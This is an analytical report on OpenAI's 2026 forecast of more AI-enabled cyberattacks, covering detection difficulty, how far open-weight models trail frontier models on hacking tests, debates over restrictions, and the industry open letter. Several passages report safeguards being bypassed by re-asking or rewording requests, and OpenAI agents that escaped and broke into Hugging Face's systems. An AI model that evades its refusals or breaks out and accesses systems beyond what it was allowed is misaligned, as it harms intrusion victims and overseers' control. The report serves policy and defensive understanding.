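Whether this was the first depends on what "fully automated" means. Anthropic had already described the 2025 campaign as the first large-scale cyberattack that ran largely without human intervention, and in September it described agents that had attacked several victims for hours or days with minimal supervision. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July with nobody directing them, though that was an accident. Someone presumably still had to set up exploit_agent and decide to use it. Even so, going from a model that did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and needed approval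 for important decisions to one that could complete an attack alone would be substantial progress in little more than a year.

Companies can also report attacks months after they happen. Anthropic took about two months to report the 2025 campaign, and Google's September report included an intrusion that was at least two months old. An attack that Google reported in mid-November could therefore have happened before OpenAI's warning.

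The fairest comparison over time is between editions of Google's series, because the same group produces them. In November 2025, the main news in Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) was that attackers had begun to use malware that could use AI to change its behavior while running. By May 2026, the main news was a zero-day apparently developed with AI, and in the November edition of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), it was attackers' growing use of autonomous groups of agents. The 2025 finding would probably not have been the main news a year later. This is reasonable evidence that attackers' methods have advanced, and it fits OpenAI's claim about sophistication.

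The number of attacks is much less clear. Google's series covers the periods before and after the warning, but it tracks notable developments rather than a fixed sample. Anthropic's account study ended in March, and the cases it published in September ran only to August. None of these sources allows a like-for-like comparison of the number of AI-enabled attacks before and after 3 September.

Google's descriptions don't help much either in identifying when AI abuse increased most, because they have been dramatic for some time. In November 2025 it announced a "new operational phase" of AI abuse. In May 2026 it was already writing about attackers using AI on an "industrial scale", and in November it said activity by agents had crossed "a significant threshold".

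More data will come, but perhaps too late to judge a forecast about "the coming months". Mengesha and colleagues compared two years of Verizon figures, each year ending in October. If Verizon keeps to that calendar, its next annual report will cover only about two months after the warning, and identifying which attackers used AI will still be difficult.

### Why it is hard to count AI-enabled attacks

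A company that suffers a break-in can examine what reached its own machines, such as commands, files and login attempts, but it usually can't see the attacker's computer, where the AI tools are. A malicious script does the same damage whether a person or a model wrote it, and a fraudulent email doesn't include a record of how it was written.

In February 2026, *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They're Happening*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, reported that the US government had no systematic way to tell whether an attack depended on new AI capabilities or on conventional methods. It predicted that the vast majority of AI-enabled attacks would be less visible than the Chinese campaign.

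Evidence that an attacker used AI varies widely in quality. The best is a record of the attacker's conversations with a model, but usually only the model's developer has one. Attackers sometimes leave behind their instructions to an agent, which are nearly as good. An attack that moves faster than a person could suggests automation, but hackers used automated tools long before they had AI. The style of the code is the weakest evidence, and it will probably get weaker. Models now write a large share of legitimate software, so an attacker who copies some of it will appear to have used AI. Attackers who do use a model may also hide it by editing the code.

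The public record probably overstates how autonomous the typical AI-enabled attack is and understates how many such attacks occur. If autonomous tools are as noisy as Otto reported, investigators will more easily spot attackers who let an agent act on its own than those who use a model less conspicuously. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain an unfamiliar system and then breaks in by hand may leave no sign of AI use.

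AI companies can see parts of an attack that victims can't, but only on their own models. Just Security and CNAS both said the Chinese campaign was discovered because the attackers had used a model that Anthropic could monitor. But Anthropic found that criminals increasingly steal customers' access keys, which makes an attack look like the legitimate customer's activity. A company may also see someone write malware without learning whether they used it.

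This makes trends in the companies' figures difficult to interpret. A company that improves its monitoring will find more abuse even if nothing else has changed. Companies will find less if attackers move to models they can download and run themselves, even if attacks are increasing. Both could happen at once, and the total would then be a poor measure of how common attacks are.

The companies that publish most of the evidence also benefit when people are worried. On the day of its November report, Google published a shorter article, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), which promoted its own AI security product. Anthropic ended its account of the Chinese campaign by recommending that security teams use AI for defense, which it also sells.

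The companies' commercial interests are not a good reason to dismiss the cases. Anthropic's admission that spies used its product to break into government agencies is embarrassing, and both companies shared information with affected organizations, so inventing cases would be risky. Commercial interests are more likely to affect which cases a company publishes and how it describes them, so a specific finding, such as 14 break-ins among 42 targets, deserves more trust than an announcement of a new era.

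Researchers would still have to agree on what to count. Woollacott (2026), in *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, reported that Google's researchers assume every attacker now uses AI in some capacity. This assumption is plausible, and it extends to all attackers what Mengesha and colleagues assumed about sophisticated attacks on the financial sector. A useful count would therefore need a stricter definition of "AI-enabled".

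Firms like Mandiant, which investigate attacks on many companies, are well placed to report how often an AI agent carried out most of the steps. They would need to check every case for the same signs of AI and publish how many cases had them and how many did not.

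## Open-weight models and how quickly they catch up

OpenAI expects attacks to spread because models around the world are becoming more capable. No developer can watch or cut off an attacker who downloads a model and runs it privately, so the forecast depends in large part on how capable downloadable models are.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer who releases a model's weights permanently loses the ability to control who uses the model, improve its filters after a failure or withdraw it. The main protection left is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, but someone with the weights can often reverse it easily.

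Attackers may not need to go to that trouble. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model, occasionally refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, but testers got past this by asking again a few times. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of its offensive tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Z.ai built several layers of protection into the next version, GLM-5.3, as Baptista and Chen reported in August 2026. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that simple techniques got past these protections between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

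Hosted models aren't always much harder to misuse than open-weight ones. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker told the models that the work was authorized. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one usage policy violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time the hacker reworded the request and continued. Uren concluded that nobody can tell legitimate security work from crime without knowing what the user intends. A company that hosts a model can still search its usage records and close a hacker's account.

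### Measuring the lag

The usual way to measure how far open-weight models trail is to find the closed model with the same score and subtract the release dates. AISI's July estimate of four to seven months works like this. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February:

June 2026 − February 2026 = 4 months

On AISI's simulated networks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a lag of just under seven months. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed.

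Results from other testers allow the same subtraction. Uren cites an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese model from late January. The model was competitive with the frontier models of the day on structured security tasks but worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. In April, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on a suite covering several subjects (*CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*). UK AISI and CAISI then jointly tested Kimi K3, which was released in July (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

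GLM-5.3 is the strongest open-weight model in these comparisons. Fasano and colleagues compared its ability to build exploits with that of Claude Mythos Preview. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed it on an index that Epoch AI compiles from many hacking benchmarks.

| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi 2.5, January 2026 | Structured security tasks (Uren) | Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, November and December 2025 | 1½ to 2 months |
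| DeepSeek V4-Pro, April 2026 | Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, April 2026 | Suite covering several subjects (CAISI) | Frontier models in general | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | "The Last Ones" (AISI) | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
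| Kimi K3, July 2026 | "The Last Ones", average steps (UK AISI and CAISI) | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 5 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | "The Last Ones", first completion (UK AISI and CAISI) | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 months |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Building exploits (Fasano and colleagues) | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Index of hacking benchmarks (Barry) | Best closed models of the time | 6 to 7 months |

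### Why the lag depends on the test

How far Kimi K3 lags behind the best models depends on the statistic used. In "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it reached step 17 on average, about as far as Opus 4.6. It also finished the attack once in ten attempts, which no model had done before Mythos Preview in April. The three-month figure understates the gap, because Mythos Preview finished three times in ten. In the same joint test, the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. On ExploitBench, they gained full control of the target program in about 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

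Open-weight models also lag less on short exercises than on long attacks, at least in AISI's tests. AISI considers its evidence on long attacks weaker because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and it can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. On one narrow test, which involved finding a common type of access-control flaw, SecureWorld's *Alert* reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored roughly 39%, ahead of Claude Code's 32 to 37%.

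"Comparable" is also imprecise. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) places DeepSeek V4-Pro's score on AISI's short tasks between those of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so the lag could be five to eight months. Similarly, *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes GLM-5.3 as close to Mythos Preview but not equal to it. Since Mythos Preview dates from April, GLM-5.3 must be slightly more than four or five months behind.

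The estimated lag can be a couple of months longer depending on the date it is counted from. Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October that the best open-weight model scored about the same as top closed models "from 6-7 months ago". Taken literally, that means late March or April, around the time of Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 would then have been four or five months behind when it came out in August, which agrees with Anthropic's comparison.

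Two security companies report similar figures using other methods. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* notes that closed models first solved tasks in one of its long-scenario tests in early 2026. Kimi K3 did so in July, four to six months later. Lyptus Research estimates a lag of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder. Lyptus found that models' time horizons happen to double over the same period, so on its tasks an open-weight model can handle work about half as long as the best closed model can.

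It is less clear whether open-weight models lag more in hacking than in general ability. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 they have lagged by an average of four months in general ability, which is less than its estimate for hacking. But DeepSeek V4-Pro was further behind on CAISI's mixed suite of tests than on AISI's hacking tasks.

A lag of four to seven months is a reasonable summary for 2026, but it matters more whether that lag holds when the frontier jumps. Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's index. An open-weight model that followed the old trend, four to seven months behind, would have taken 11 to 14 months to match it, arriving between March and June 2027. GLM-5.3 came close in less than five months. AISI had warned in July that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat the April jump, but they largely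 repeated it on building exploits.

Open-weight models have caught up less on whole attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, but it trailed the leading models.

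OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes "a rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026". If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model will match GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability between January and April 2027. That would roughly fit "the coming months" in OpenAI's forecast. But the estimate assumes Chinese developers will match this advance as fast as they matched the one in April, and one precedent is weak evidence for that.

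### Is it pointless to restrict frontier models?

Uren calls trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to focus less on guardrails and export bans and more on securing their own and companies' systems. Schneier, in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, expects that monitoring users for malicious requests "could buy us a few months at best", because models that people run themselves won't have such monitoring. He also doubts that developers can remove the dangerous knowledge from models, since finding flaws and fixing them require the same knowledge.

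Saxe goes further in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, arguing that the restrictions do harm because they kept defenders away from a model that Anthropic's staff monitor around the clock, while attackers were about to get open-weight models that nobody monitors. This is somewhat unfair to Anthropic, which did give Mythos Preview to selected defenders, but most defenders did not get access.

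Some of these arguments exaggerate how good open-weight models are. Schneier wrote in July that they were "just as good as the frontier models", especially when used in groups. The joint test of Kimi K3 that month found a large gap between it and frontier models, although it did not test groups of models.

AISI's figures give little support to the argument, which defenders of restrictions could make, that a powerful model is expensive to run. A full attempt at "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If Kimi K3 costs as much to run as GLM-5.2, each completed attack would cost about $460 at one success in ten attempts.

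Those are the developers' advertised prices, though, and an attacker who pays a developer for access gives up the privacy of a downloaded copy. Most people can't realistically run GLM-5.3 at home, because its 320 billion parameters take up about 320 gigabytes of memory at one byte each, far more than an ordinary computer has. An attacker can rent a large enough server, but that leaves payment records. Saxe expects businesses to emerge that run such models for attackers, which would remove most of this obstacle.

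A better reply is that attackers still need skill. Uren himself wrote in June that criminals could not just ask an open-weight model to run a whole campaign, and that expert users were gaining the most. Lambert (2026) argues in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that an exploit is only one step of an attack. Someone with a web browser exploit, for example, must still get victims to visit a malicious page.

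Attackers may not want the most advanced skills. In September, Sanabria (2026) argued in *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index* that opportunistic criminals did well enough with flaws that were years old, and reported seeing no increase in the use of zero-days. If so, how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier matters less to most victims than the capabilities those models reached some time ago. In August, Johnson (2026) reported in *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* that researchers were increasingly worried about cheaper, more efficient models, partly for this reason.

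The case Uren describes suggests that a lack of skill is not a reliable barrier to hacking. The hacker was careless enough to edit his own résumé on the server he used for his attacks, and he often gave the models only vague instructions, but they did most of the technical work. Uren thinks the hacker could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs locally. This is Uren's judgment rather than a test result, but it is plausible because Opus 4.5 dates from November 2025 and open-weight models matched it on some hacking tasks by April.

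The strongest argument for restrictions is that even a short delay helps. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before criminals had a comparable model. A delay also reduces losses when defenders don't use the extra time. In case B of the invented example based on Murray and colleagues' formula, better models added $40 million a year to victims' losses, so a five-month delay would save victims about $17 million.

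A head start helps defenders more when fixes reach users quickly. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment on the Firefox browser, whose developers publish some fixes before users receive them. GLM-5.3 worked out the flaws from the published fixes and built a working attack for about $1,000 of computing. A defender who finds a flaw early and publishes the fix can therefore help attackers until users have the update. Large software companies can shorten that delay, but a hospital or water utility with equipment it rarely updates may remain exposed long after the head start has ended.

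Events since Z.ai released GLM-5.3 don't settle the dispute. Lambert argued in an earlier post that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April, since little had visibly changed more than a month after people could download GLM-5.3. "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software, came after that post. On 30 October Lambert still largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it. The disclosures are ambiguous evidence because they show that someone, often a defender, found a flaw, but not that an attacker used it. A month with few reported attacks also proves little, because companies report attacks late.

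Uren, Schneier and Saxe are probably right that restrictions cannot keep these skills from criminals for long. Restrictions still help, because a five-month delay is useful to the people who maintain major software. The delay is much less useful to organizations that cannot get the restricted models or install fixes quickly.

### How defenders use open-weight models

Hugging Face's switch to GLM-5.2 during its emergency in July is the clearest example. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, calling for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so Delangue has a commercial reason to say this, but the episode supports his view.

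Filters stopped a real victim who was examining an attack, while Uren's hacker, a criminal who claimed to have permission, met almost no resistance. The two cases probably involved different models, so comparing them doesn't measure how often filters go wrong. But it shows why defenders value a model whose developer can't refuse them during an incident.

Open-weight models have other advantages for security work. AISI points out that organizations can run them without sending data to the developer, and that the developer cannot change or retire them later. An investigator handling stolen passwords or a customer's private files has good reason to keep them in-house. The low price also helps, because checking a large body of old code takes many runs. Uren notes that security researchers are getting better at finding flaws with open-weight models, even ones weaker than the best closed models.

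According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai justified GLM-5.3 by citing the needs of defenders, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should have access to advanced tools and that a few closed-model companies should not control them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai also gave vetted security partners two weeks with the model before releasing the weights. That is much shorter than the months defenders had with Mythos Preview, but it is an attempt to combine a head start with open release.

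Small organizations may benefit less from open-weight models than Z.ai suggests. Hugging Face, an AI company, has the staff and machines to set up a large model during a crisis. A town water utility with one part-time technician could download the same model and have no way to run it. A hosted model with technical support, which OpenAI offers, may well suit such an organization better.

### OpenAI's commercial interest

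OpenAI also competes with open-weight models. For tasks that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, AISI put the cost per task at $12.50 with Opus and $0.28 with DeepSeek, based on the developers' advertised prices. OpenAI sells its models in the same market as Anthropic, and stands to gain if customers or regulators come to see cheap Chinese models as dangerous. On 17 August its president, Greg Brockman, responded to the launch of GLM-5.3 by publicly warning about open-weight models with advanced hacking skills. Less than three weeks later, he announced the $1 billion program, according to Axios.

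Stressing other developers' models also draws attention away from the misuse of OpenAI's own. GPT-5.2 was one of the two models that helped Uren's hacker break into those 14 companies, and it ran on servers where OpenAI could have intervened.

Still, OpenAI's warning has independent support. AISI and CAISI, which have no models to sell, both found open-weight models within months of the frontier. Anthropic shares OpenAI's commercial interest, but its finding that GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview weakens its own claim to a lead. OpenAI's commercial interest is a better reason to question its remedy than to question its warning. The $1 billion subsidizes OpenAI's own models, and some defenders might benefit more from help running an open-weight model themselves.

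## The open letter of August 2026 and its critics

On 23 August 2026, four days before the open letter, The Guardian published an interview with Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. He told people to prepare for "ongoing, persistent attacks", as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Exec Tells People to Expect Routine AI-Driven Cyberattacks* (2026). Lehane expected attackers to use open-source models, which he said were only a few months behind the best closed ones. He said their targets would need "really superior models to fend them off".

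Lehane went further than the letter, which is about companies and public services, by telling the public that attacks would become routine. His remark about superior models also works as a sales pitch, whether or not he meant it as one, because OpenAI sells such models.

OpenAI's forecasts became more definite during August. On 10 August, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) said that attackers would "increasingly" use AI, at unprecedented speed and scale. By 27 August, OpenAI expected far more widespread attacks within "the coming months". Z.ai's launch of GLM-5.3 between those dates may be part of the reason.

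### What the signatories asked for

The letter sets out three principles: current security practices won't be enough, more defenders need AI that is good at security work, and the response has to be collective. The signatories then address four groups.

| Group | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Every organization | Give cyber defense priority over everything except critical operations, fix the most dangerous weaknesses first, and protect systems that can't be patched in other ways |
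| Security companies and technology partners | Keep testing defenses against frontier models, help operators of essential services install tools and check fixes, and share intelligence about threats |
| Governments | Pay for defense where essential services lack staff or money, speed up "trusted access" programs, coordinate the response to incidents and impose costs on attackers |
| Frontier AI companies | Give defenders access to models, significant funding, training and practical help, and make AI agents traceable |

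Some of these requests would benefit the companies that made them. The AI companies run the trusted access programs, including OpenAI's Daybreak, and governments that fund cyber defense would spend some of the money on the signatories' products. But OpenAI and the other signatories also advised organizations to use "capable, lower-cost models for broad coverage" and save frontier models for the hardest problems, which suggests they didn't write the letter only to sell frontier models.

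The letter contains no data on attacks and cites no studies. This is a weakness, because several signatories must have relevant records. Zurich insures companies, CrowdStrike investigates break-ins, and Okta and Snowflake have dealt with breaches affecting their own customers. Even a few figures from them would have helped readers check the forecast.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026) cited a CrowdStrike finding, absent from the letter, that attackers picked up 88% of newly published demonstration exploits within 48 hours in the first half of the year. This supports the letter's call for urgency, since few small organizations can install a fix in two days. It is weaker evidence for the forecast of more AI-enabled attacks, because it doesn't show whether the attackers used AI or had become faster.

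### What the signatures show

SiliconANGLE called the list of signatories "unusually broad for a document of this kind". Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, which compete with OpenAI, signed the letter. So did the security companies Palo Alto Networks and Fortinet, and likely targets such as Citigroup, Mastercard and Visa. Cirrone noted that Hugging Face had signed too, less than seven weeks after OpenAI's models broke into its systems.

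The blog flyingpenguin, which strongly criticized the letter, counted 116 signatories soon after publication. It could verify 108 of them, 87 of which were American, a high share for a letter calling for a "global response". The list later grew to more than 150 organizations besides OpenAI, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access*.

In flyingpenguin's table of signatories, 29 (a quarter of the total) fall into two categories of security vendors. About 20 are banks, payment companies, insurers or other financial firms. None is a hospital, a water utility or a government body, although the letter names hospitals and water treatment plants as at risk.

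The blog argued that the victims missing from the signatories either were never asked, which would make the letter a sales document, or declined because they didn't believe the forecast. But a hospital might agree with the letter and still not sign because its lawyers object or it doesn't want to advertise weak defenses. Governments also had less reason to sign a corporate letter because the Five Eyes agencies had published their own warning in June.

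The blog's claim that nobody from the three threatened sectors had signed was also overstated. Its own table lists two telecoms companies, Deutsche Telekom and Lumen, as signatories from the third sector, the infrastructure that powers the internet.

Still, the pattern fits the suspicion that sellers were keener on the letter than buyers. In April OpenAI had named 17 companies with access to its restricted security models, and flyingpenguin counted nine of them among the signatories. Seven of the nine technology and security companies signed, but only two of the eight financial firms did. The banks that did not sign, including JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs, had access to the models and are obvious targets for cyberattacks. Some may have signed later, and large banks are cautious about public statements, so this is only weak evidence that they doubted the forecast.

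The absence of industrial security companies is harder to explain by commercial interest. Dragos, Nozomi and Forescout protect the kind of equipment that hackers attacked in July and would gain from a surge in spending on its security, but none of them was on the list that flyingpenguin examined. Either OpenAI didn't approach them, which would be odd for a letter about water systems, or who signed depended on something other than the prospect of sales.

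The signatures show that many large companies were willing to back the warning publicly. But everyone signed the same sentence, and signing required almost nothing of them, so the signatures don't amount to 150 separate forecasts. The financial firms' signatures are probably the most persuasive, because a bank gains little from telling its customers that ordinary security won't be enough.

### No deadlines and no money

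Axios pointed out on the day of publication that the signatories had made no commitments, set no deadlines and promised no specific investments. Several security experts made the same complaint in CPO Magazine's *“Limited Window” to Harden Cyber Defense Against AI Requires a Collective Effort*. John Strand, the owner of Black Hills Information Security, said that many of the signatories make billions from security and could give some services to towns for free. He thought only the recommendation to share detection methods and the traces intruders leave had "some teeth".

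Donald McFarlane, an adviser to the security company Xcape, saw "a little bit" of a familiar pattern in which "industry identifies an emergency; government buys industry's solution". Before governments spent money on AI, he wanted to know that the basics had been paid for, such as taking programmable logic controllers off the public internet, keeping backups and making somebody responsible for security. The July attacks on exposed controllers at American water utilities support his argument.

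OpenAI partly met the objection a week later. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is*, reported that the company had offered $1 billion in AI credits, which is a large commitment even though credits are not cash. But the offer came from one company on a list of more than 150, and it didn't add deadlines or targets to the letter.

OpenAI also arranged a meeting to discuss how to get AI tools to defenders, including those in public services. Axios' *OpenAI convening security leaders ahead of cyber announcement* (2026) reported that OpenAI expected about 300 security leaders from Fortune 100 companies to attend. These large companies can help their smaller suppliers and customers, but they are not the organizations that most need a subsidy.

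### Warning about a danger they help to create

John Gallagher of Viakoo, which secures industrial and internet-connected devices, told SiliconANGLE that a developer looks "kind of like an arsonist selling fire extinguishers" when it releases ever more capable models while warning of disaster within months.

The timing lent his criticism some support. Five days after the letter, OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating and said it would release the model soon, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Limiting Astra's most advanced security features to a few testers reduces the risk that criminals will use OpenAI's own model, but it doesn't address the complaint that OpenAI profits both from more capable models and from the defenses they make necessary.

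OpenAI's reply is, in effect, Lehane's argument about open-source models. If other developers will release similar models within months anyway, a pause at OpenAI would leave defenders with weaker tools and attackers no worse off. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that other developers would advance just as quickly without OpenAI. They may not, because a developer can train its model partly on the output of a better one, a technique called distillation. On 30 September, OpenAI's *Security* page listed a post about disrupting "a coordinated model-distillation campaign". If open-weight developers learn from closed models this way, the leading companies influence how soon the danger they describe arrives.

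Talking up the danger also has drawbacks for AI companies. Saxe, who founded the team at Meta that tested models' hacking skill, told ChinaTalk that the US government had temporarily blocked the release of Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 because of their hacking abilities. A company that wants to release models quickly has some reason to play down that risk.

Despite his jibe about arsonists, Gallagher accepted the letter's technical premise and disagreed mainly with its optimism about defenders. He described the pace of repairs in critical infrastructure as "glacial", because operators have to negotiate maintenance windows and a machine that fails to restart can cost a fortune. The signatories had partly anticipated this by recommending other protections for systems that nobody can safely patch. But if Gallagher is right and attacks surge within months, many of the weaknesses the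 letter describes will still be unfixed.

### The companies' own break-ins

Jake Williams, who teaches at the security advisory firm IANS Research, told CPO Magazine that the AI companies had a "very real conflict of interest" because their agents had recently escaped. He suspected them of trying to replace "we screwed up" with the idea that AI-powered break-ins are inevitable. The letter does not mention the escapes, although Hugging Face signed it.

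Others agreed that the companies had been careless. Saxe said that known security practices would have stopped the escapes, and described a "Wild West feeling" among the teams that train and test models under great pressure to release quickly. In Tech.co's *OpenAI Leader*, Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, called the Hugging Face breach a governance failure. He also thought it showed that the ability to attack was developing faster than organizations were putting defenses in place.

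OpenAI had made some changes by then. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported the pause and new security protocols on 18 August. Tech.co listed measures including closer monitoring of the reasoning that models write out as they work and a round-the-clock system for escalating alerts. These measures are a better response to the charge of carelessness than anything in the letter.

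Williams was less fair about the message. The signatories predicted more attacks but did not say they would succeed, and wrote that decisive action could make the digital world "much more secure". That is close to Williams's own view that break-ins are not inevitable. The letter would still have been more persuasive if the companies had admitted in it that their agents had just broken into other people's systems.

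### Defenders who lost access

OpenAI removed some defenders' access to its own program a week before it signed a letter about giving more defenders access to AI. On 19 August, users began reporting in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's community forum, that they could no longer use Daybreak Blue, the tier for common defensive work. One had passed verification on 11 August, and another had used the program for more than a month.

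OpenAI confirms the removals on a help page, saying it "corrected a technical issue in our verification process" and removed access from affected individual accounts. It calls this its own error and apologizes. Affected users may reapply, but OpenAI doesn't guarantee they will regain access.

OpenAI's explanations don't make clear what went wrong. The help page suggests that the faulty process had approved people without checking them properly, in which case removing them was a sensible precaution, because a criminal with approved access would face fewer safeguards. But a notice in the forum thread said access was lost "due to a technical issue", which sounds more as if OpenAI had accidentally cut off properly approved users. OpenAI referred to "a limited set of users" and published no number. The forum posts don't establish how many of them were professional security researchers.

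Regaining access was a bigger problem than the original mistake. Several users reported that the new check rejected them, and at least two said it locked them out after three attempts. OpenAI's support staff cannot override or explain a result, and the company allows no appeals. Large customers can deal with an account team instead. The signatories had asked governments to "broaden access to defensive capabilities for other defenders", but OpenAI was not yet doing this reliably for individuals in its own program.

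### Do experts expect the surge within months?

Most critics of the letter attacked its motives or remedies, not its timescale. Gallagher accepted the technical premise and Williams agreed that AI was "absolutely changing" cybersecurity, but neither offered a different date. Diana Kelley of Noma Security told SiliconANGLE that AI was changing the economics of attacks faster than most organizations were fixing old weaknesses. Her comment supports the forecast that attacks will increase but gives little evidence of when.

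Some people had called for urgent action before the letter. Chris Krebs, who led CISA during the first Trump administration, told Axios in July that security leaders should warn their boards "now". Andrew Rubin, founder of the security company Illumio, said, "Our defenses are not prepared to keep up." Both were reacting to the Hugging Face breach, which was also part of the evidence OpenAI was responding to.

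The most important official support for the "months" timeline is still the Five Eyes statement from June. The agencies had no models to sell and may have seen secret intelligence about attackers. But they probably learned much of what they know about the models from the companies that built them, so their judgment isn't fully independent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

Saxe gave the most detailed reasons for expecting a slower change, although the ChinaTalk interview was not about the letter. He said that AI had so far helped defenders more, letting them fix tens of thousands of vulnerabilities, while attackers still relied mostly on deceiving people and on known flaws. Models could now carry out an entire attack, but he thought it might take another year before they could do so stealthily. Saxe has since co-founded a security company, so he also has a commercial interest, though playing down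 the immediate threat would not obviously help him sell security.

His view challenges OpenAI's claim about sophistication more than its claim about spread. An attacker doesn't need stealth against a utility that isn't monitoring its network, so noisy attacks could multiply well before models learn to avoid detection. Until then, the same models would be much less useful against a bank with a good security team.

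Saxe also called it "basically impossible" to predict exactly how the risk will develop, and said that no part of the US government was tracking how attackers and defenders use AI. He is trying to set up an organization to do that and said that donors were willing to pay for it, but he still needed someone to run it who understood AI, cybersecurity and the statistics of things that nobody can observe directly.

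## The $1 billion program and the argument for acting early

OpenAI's forecast doesn't explain by itself why the company responded with subsidized AI instead of, for example, money for new equipment. OpenAI makes the connection across several documents, in four steps:

1. Attackers will get better AI, so AI-enabled attacks will spread. In an action plan from April 2026, OpenAI argued that advanced AI abilities spread quickly because techniques become known and competitors adapt.
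2. Defenders are ahead for now. In OpenAI's *Defense Factory*, a guide to how it secures its own systems, the company gives two reasons: defenders can let AI agents read their own code, and they can use frontier models while attackers rely on open-weight ones.
3. Many organizations that run essential services can't use this head start, because they have small budgets, few specialists and aging systems.
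4. Someone should therefore subsidize their access to good models before attackers catch up.

The claim that attackers will get better models is well supported, since open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by only four to seven months in 2026.

The head start applies less widely than OpenAI suggests. Letting an agent read the code mainly helps the code's owner, such as a software company or a bank that wrote its own payment system. A water utility buys its controllers and usually can't inspect or change their software. Not all attackers rely on open-weight models, either. The criminals described in Anthropic's September report used the company's ordinary commercial models.

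The conclusion also depends on good models being what these organizations lack most, a premise OpenAI doesn't defend at any length. Some may have more urgent needs, such as another technician or a new firewall.

### Can defenders finish in time?

A head start is only useful to defenders who can finish the work before it runs out. For a given flaw, the condition is roughly:

time to get the tools + find the flaw + prepare a fix + install it < time attackers need to catch up

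OpenAI's chart of the defender's window shows it as the gap between the defenses organizations have in place and the abilities of widely available models. OpenAI labels the curves as illustrative, not as measurements or a forecast, so the chart can't show whether defenders have enough time.

The table below applies the condition to two kinds of repair. **Its numbers are invented**, though the head start of 22 weeks, or about five months, is within the range for open-weight models in 2026. One organization has a flaw in software that its maker can patch. The other has an old controller and can only fix the problem by replacing it.

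| Invented figures, in weeks | Software, without AI | Software, with AI | Controller, without AI | Controller, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get access to the AI tools | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Find and confirm the flaw | 20 | 1 | 20 | 1 |
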